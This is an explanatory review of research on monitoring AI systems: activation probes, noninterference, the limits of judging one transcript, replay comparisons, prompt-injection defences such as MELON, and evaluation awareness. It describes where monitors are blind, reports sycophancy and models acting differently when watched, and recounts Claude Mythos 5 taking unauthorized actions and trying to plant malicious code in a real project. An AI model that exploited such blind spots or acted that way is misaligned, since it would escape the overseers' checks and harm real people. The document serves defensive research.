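A harmful-intent probe's false alarms often come from technical terms that appear in both harmful and legitimate requests. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) therefore trained probes to rely on more than one high score. They averaged the scores in every 16-token window, then took the mean of the eight highest averages. For harmless prompts, they also penalized scores that varied too much. They didn't penalize variation in harmful prompts, where the evidence can be scattered, because doing so made detection worse.

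At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method increased detection by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. The rule makes the probe less sensitive to isolated words, but the windows overlap, so one extreme token can raise 16 of them at once. The evidence therefore may not come from separate parts of the text.

No pooling rule is best in every setting. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a learned attention rule did worse than a simple mean in one set of tests, especially on longer responses. This may be because harmful examples were rare, so the probe had little chance to learn which tokens mattered.

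### A probe with memory

Alfano and colleagues replaced fixed pooling with a small recurrent network. The network reduces the 5,120 activations of each token to 64 numbers and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers. Training determines what the memory retains. The researchers compared the network with other monitors on long sessions with AI agents, dividing each session into passages. They set every monitor to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate dataset.

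| Monitor | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent probe | 93.1% | 10.8% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3, a language model reading the text | 72.7% | 7.2% |

The comparison with Kimi K3 favours the probe, which was trained on over a million labelled passages of the same kind. A language model labelled each passage in several steps, while Kimi K3 had only one step to judge it. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. The comparison therefore shows that a specialized probe can be very effective, but not that activations contain more evidence than the text.

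The training labels can also merge safe and unsafe cases. A single label for a whole session puts a harmful request and the model's refusal in the same category. In one comparison, probes trained on session labels were slightly better than probes trained on passage labels at deciding whether a session contained any harm (0.958 against 0.947), but much worse at locating the harmful requests (0.641 against 0.900, where guessing would give 0.5).

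The probes and the language models both became less accurate at detection as the text before a passage grew longer. The recurrent probe also starts each conversation with an empty memory, so it can't connect a request with one that the same user made the day before.

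## Dangers that no single transcript can show

A longer memory would let a probe connect today's request with yesterday's, but it would not reveal dangers that consist of a difference between two runs when only one of them took place. Suppose a customer of a shared AI service asks which delivery address is on file, and the assistant replies "12 Mill Lane". The answer is correct if that is the customer's own address, but it is a leak if the service has mixed up its records and the address belongs to another customer. The complete transcript is the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads all of it cannot tell them apart. An overseer could do so by changing the other customer's address, repeating the request and checking whether the reply changes.

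### Properties of two runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) sets out the general theory. An ordinary safety property forbids something that one run can show, such as sending data over the network after reading a file. *Noninterference* is the rule that one user's secret inputs must not affect what another user sees. Whether a run obeys this rule depends on what the system would have done in a different run.

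Noninterference for a system without randomness is a standard example of a *2-safety property*, meaning that two runs are always enough to prove a violation. Other properties can need more. For example, if a system splits a secret into *k* shares and must never reveal all of them across its runs, proving a violation can take *k* runs. No finite number of runs can prove that a system has violated a limit on its average response time over all runs, because later runs could still bring the average down.

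Engineers can check a 2-safety property by running two copies of a system side by side and treating the pair as one system. A violation is then an ordinary bad state of the pair, in which both copies received the same public inputs but gave different outputs. The concrete state is the pair of runs, and a single transcript is an abstraction that drops one of them, so safe and unsafe pairs end up in the same cell.

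*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents. In one example, an agent may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. It offers slot 10 if a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine on its own, but together they show that the offer depends on why the user is busy. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violations of this kind. Any single run could have come from a harmless system that always makes the same offer, so the monitor can't flag it without risking a false alarm.

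They also showed the example to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials. The ninth blocked something in three, but also in one of 30 harmless trials. When the models saw both runs, eight flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17. Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models flagged harmless pairs, so the test shows that the models can notice the difference but not how many false alarms they would raise.

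Step-by-step checks can miss some dangers that arise within a single run. In another test, an agent based on Qwen3-30B made calendar disclosures that were each allowed but together revealed more than the user had agreed to. This happened in 22 of 60 runs, and it still happened in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the agent's task. A guard that kept a running total of disclosures prevented it completely and blocked none of the harmless runs.

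### How much one transcript can reveal

The theorem does not rule out monitors that accept some false alarms, and some leaks are easy to spot. If the assistant says "Your delivery address is O+", it has probably revealed somebody's blood group. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) works out the best any monitor can do with a single transcript.

Xu measures monitors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of clean transcripts they approve. A monitor that approves everything, blocks everything or tosses a coin scores 50%. The limit on this score depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between clean and leaking transcripts. To find the TV, take any set of transcripts and compare the probability that a clean run produces one of them with the probability that a leaking run does. The TV is the largest difference for any set. It is 0 if both kinds of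 run produce every transcript equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same transcript.

Let *A* be the set of transcripts that a monitor approves. A clean transcript falls in *A* with probability P₀(*A*), and a leaking one with probability P₁(*A*). Then

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P₀(*A*) + 1 − P₁(*A*)] = ½ + ½ × [P₀(*A*) − P₁(*A*)]

By definition, no set makes the difference in the last bracket larger than TV, so

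balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

The best monitor reaches this limit by approving a transcript only if it is more likely to come from a clean run than from a leaking one. Suppose each clean run shows one of two street addresses, equally often, while leaking runs show each address a quarter of the time and a blood group half of the time. TV is then 0.5. The best monitor blocks only transcripts that show a blood group, so it approves every clean transcript and catches half of the leaks. Its balanced accuracy is 75%, which matches the formula.

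Xu then splits a monitor's error, the distance between its balanced accuracy and 100%, into three parts:

- The *irreducible* part, ½ − ½ × TV, is the error that even the best monitor makes with one transcript.
- The *knowledge* part, ½ × (TV − TV_H), comes from facts the monitor lacks. TV_H is the largest difference P₀(*A*) − P₁(*A*) that any monitor with the same knowledge could achieve.
- The *utilisation* part, ½ + ½ × TV_H − balanced accuracy, comes from evidence that the monitor could have used but didn't.

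If TV is 0.8, TV_H is 0.6 and the monitor scores 65%, the irreducible part of the error is 10 points, the knowledge part is 10 and the remaining part is 15. Better instructions or a better model can reduce only the remaining part. Reducing the knowledge part requires more facts, and the irreducible part requires evidence from outside the transcript.

### Nine monitors measured against the limit

To apply the bound, Xu needed transcripts with a known TV. The tests use 40 kinds of personal data, each with four interchangeable values. A program picks two of the four and randomly assigns one to the customer and the other to someone else, with equal odds. A clean transcript shows the customer's value and a leaking one shows the other person's. Both kinds of transcript therefore show each value equally often, so TV is exactly 0. To make leaks more visible, the program takes a chosen share of the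 leaked values from a different kind of data, such as a blood group in place of an address. If the share is 30%, TV is 0.3.

At TV = 0, all nine language models scored about 50%, which is the best possible result. At TV = 1, a 20-line program scored 100% by looking up whether the value belonged to the requested kind of data, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

Unlike the program, the models had no list of the possible values. Xu still counts the whole shortfall as utilisation, because anyone who knows what an address looks like can tell that "O+" isn't one. In a control test that isolates the knowledge part, TV was also 1, but the value that revealed a leak was an ordinary one of the right kind, so only someone who knew how the program chose values could recognize the leak. The models averaged 49.8% on this test.

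Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the request. The average for the seven models tested with and without it rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to the limit. At TV = 0 the instruction made almost no difference (50.3% before, 49.2% after), as the theorem requires. Xu concludes that the models fell short mostly because they didn't know what to check, rather than because they lacked ability. More capable models were not noticeably closer to the limit, though nine models are too few to reveal anything but a strong trend.

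The original prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. They had to judge only whether a session was "safe to release" and give a bare verdict in at most 40 tokens. With room to reason, a model might have thought of the check on its own. The models tested ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Much stronger models now exist and may well close most of the gap at TV = 1, but no model can beat 50% at TV = 0.

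### An imagined second run and a real one

When TV = 0, the monitor needs a second run. Xu compared a hypothetical second run, which the monitor had to work out itself, with a real one, in which a program ran the same request with different data from the other customer. Some monitors also received a rule to block the reply if the stated value differed between the runs and approve it otherwise. The table gives the average balanced accuracy.

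| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100.0% |

Imagining a second run can't help because the model derives that run from the first transcript, so the bound still applies. In 62% of cases, the models repeated the value they had seen. Their guesses matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, while picking one of the four values at random would have matched 25% of the time. When they imagined a different value, they followed the rule and blocked the reply only 15% of the time. Xu points out that it is sensible to ignore evidence one has just made up, but the right answer is then that the case can't be decided. When Xu offered that answer as an option, the models chose it 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B instead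 approved 98% of leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean transcripts.

The results were similar with a real bug in a server that runs language models for many users. The server reused stored results when two requests had the same short code, and Xu searched for a request whose code matched another customer's. Monitors scored 51.0% with one transcript, 63.5% with two runs, and 92.6% when they also had the rule.

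A second run helped less reliably with *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user already thinks. The second run presents the same claim from a user with the opposite opinion. Results from one transcript were again at chance (49.6%). Two runs with the rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on leaks but 50% on sycophancy, so a company that tested its monitor only on leaks could be using one that detects sycophancy no better than chance. Two of seven models also lost up to 39 points when sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns.

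### How many replays are needed

Two runs can agree by accident. When a leaking system shows the other customer's value, the overseer puts a random one of four values in that customer's record before each replay. The first replay can show any value, and each later one matches it with a probability of ¼. All *k* replays therefore agree with a probability of (¼)^(*k*−1), or 4^(1−*k*), and the monitor then misses the leak. A clean system always shows the same value, so an ideal monitor never flags it. The balanced accuracy is

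½ × [(1 − 4^(1−*k*)) + 1] = 1 − ½ × 4^(1−*k*)

| Monitor | 2 replays | 4 replays | 8 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Models comparing only the value | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Models told to block any difference | 78.9% | 91.9% | 91.2% |

The figures in the last row should be about 50%, because the system reworded its replies each time and a monitor that blocks any difference should block nearly everything. But six of the seven models did not follow the instruction and compared only the values. Qwen 2.5 72B followed it and scored 54% with eight replays. Xu warns against relying on models to repair a bad rule.

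Replays also require a way to rerun a system safely, since an overseer can't send a customer's email eight times to see whether the text changes. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, reruns an agent's step under up to four conditions without carrying out the resulting actions. *CascadeLedger* (2026) used about eight paired replays per record to find the first decision in a chain that depended on hidden information. It identified the exact decision in 97.5% of cases with planted faults. Faults that occurred at random were the hardest to locate.

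### Choosing what to compare

Comparing only the stated value works if the leak is in that value. Xu also tested replies that mentioned a second piece of information in passing, which could leak too:

| What the monitor compared | Leaks caught in the requested value | Leaks caught elsewhere | Clean traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested value | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| The whole reply | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

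The choice of what to compare is itself an abstraction. A monitor that looks only at the address cannot distinguish two pairs of runs that differ only in whether the reply revealed another customer's illness.

Xu shows that this dilemma is hard to avoid. Suppose a reply has *m* parts, a leak is equally likely to be in any of them, and each part changes harmlessly between runs with probability *q*. A monitor that compares *s* parts leaves a clean pair alone only if none of those parts changes, which has a probability of (1 − *q*)^*s*. Its balanced accuracy works out as

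½ × [1 + (*s*/*m*) × (1 − *q*)^*s*]

With 20 parts and *q* = 0.1, comparing one part gives 52%, comparing ten gives 59%, and comparing all 20 gives 56%. No choice of *s* does better than 59%. If *q* falls to 0.01, comparing all 20 gives 91%. Reducing harmless variation, for example by comparing the facts in a reply instead of its wording, therefore helps more than searching for the best number of parts. Someone still has to decide which facts count. The formula also assumes that the parts vary independently.

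The wrong comparison can also suggest a leak that isn't there. Pandey and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the secret reason for a busy slot affect which slots it offered. Their first analysis found a strong signal that persisted across repeated trials. When they read the replies, they found that the offered slots were identical. Their program had been counting a word, and the replies happened to be phrased differently. After correcting the analysis, they found no leaks in 80 runs.

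A test can miss an influence if it looks for the wrong sign. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) examines whether text in one model role's private reasoning affects another role's output. One test planted odd phrases in the private text and looked for them in the output. It found none, whether the private text was visible or masked, because models tend not to repeat irrelevant nonsense. Another test changed the private text and measured how the probability of the same output shifted. It gave an influence rate of 54.4% when the text was visible and 13.6% when it was masked.

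Sometimes two runs are suspicious because they agree. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for agents that obey instructions hidden in a web page or email. It runs the agent again with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, those calls probably came from the hidden instructions. The method compares only the calls, because the wording around them varies. With GPT-4o and an additional defence in the prompt, attacks succeeded 0.32% of the time.

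Overseers who can't rerun a system can compare existing records. Xu cites two 2026 studies that did this. Stein and colleagues searched sets of 10 to 600 records for abuse spread across them. Hills and colleagues studied attacks hidden in a series of changes to a program. Letting monitors read more of the history left them easy to evade, but adding a monitor that tracked links between suspicious changes cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped from 93% to 47%. These methods find patterns that occurred but, unlike a replay, don't test what would have happened with different data.

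Judging by their published designs, none of the six agent safeguards that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares two runs. But a developer can also prevent the leak by withholding the secret from the agent. An agent that sees only which slots are free can't reveal why the others are busy, though it also can't use those reasons to help its user. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a programming language for agents and a computer-checked proof that every program written in it satisfies a form of noninterference.

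### Behaviour that depends on being watched

Finding out whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested also requires comparing two runs. Xu did not test this, and it is harder than testing for leaks because an overseer can't directly change what a model believes the way they can change another customer's address. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), telling models that they were talking to real users did not effectively convince them. If a model thinks it is being tested in both runs, it may behave well in both, and the comparison will wrongly suggest that thinking it is being tested makes no difference.

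A model's internal activity provides a partial check on whether the two runs really differ. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, with scores above 0.7 where guessing gives 0.5. These scores are too low to settle individual cases. A model may also recognize a test without acting on it, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only recognition.

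Even with a real contrast, one pair of runs is rarely enough, because a language model's behaviour varies from run to run. Xu proves that the number of runs needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the total variation distance between the model's behaviour under the two conditions. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in how often a model breaks a rule requires on the order of 100 runs per condition, and detecting a difference of 1 point requires on the order of 10,000.

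A comparison can add information even when a transcript is already alarming, as a 2026 incident shows. During security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. In its reasoning, the model treated the targets as simulated, so a reader might conclude that it had only misunderstood the situation.

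Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation and also asked the model directly about its situation. The model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This makes a simple misunderstanding a less convincing explanation for the attacks, and a transcript of an attack could not have shown this on its own. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

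### A flawed benchmark that two AI judges approved

Xu added the coin toss to fix a problem in the first version of the tests. In that version, each of the 40 kinds of data had one handwritten pair of values, one for the customer and one for the other person. Two leading language models checked whether a single transcript could reveal which was which, and both approved all 40 pairs.

A count then revealed a bias. In 28 pairs, one value was clearly larger, later or of a higher grade, and in 25 of those pairs that value was the other person's. By chance alone, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 36,000 tries. A monitor could therefore beat 50% by treating large values as suspect.

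The bias had distorted several results. One model that had seemed stuck at 50% under every method reached 79% on the repaired test. The apparent finding that reasoning made monitors worse reversed. Monitors that knew the customer's true value but had no rule scored 68.2%, down from 90%, which they had reached partly by exploiting the bias. Later, the effect of naming what to check overturned a fourth claim, that the gap between the models and the limit did not depend on the models' capability.

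Xu concludes that researchers should prove such a property instead of asking AI judges whether it seems to hold. The two judges' agreement was weak evidence because the bias was a pattern across pairs. Each pair looked reasonable on its own, so even a perfect judge that considered them one at a time would have missed the bias.
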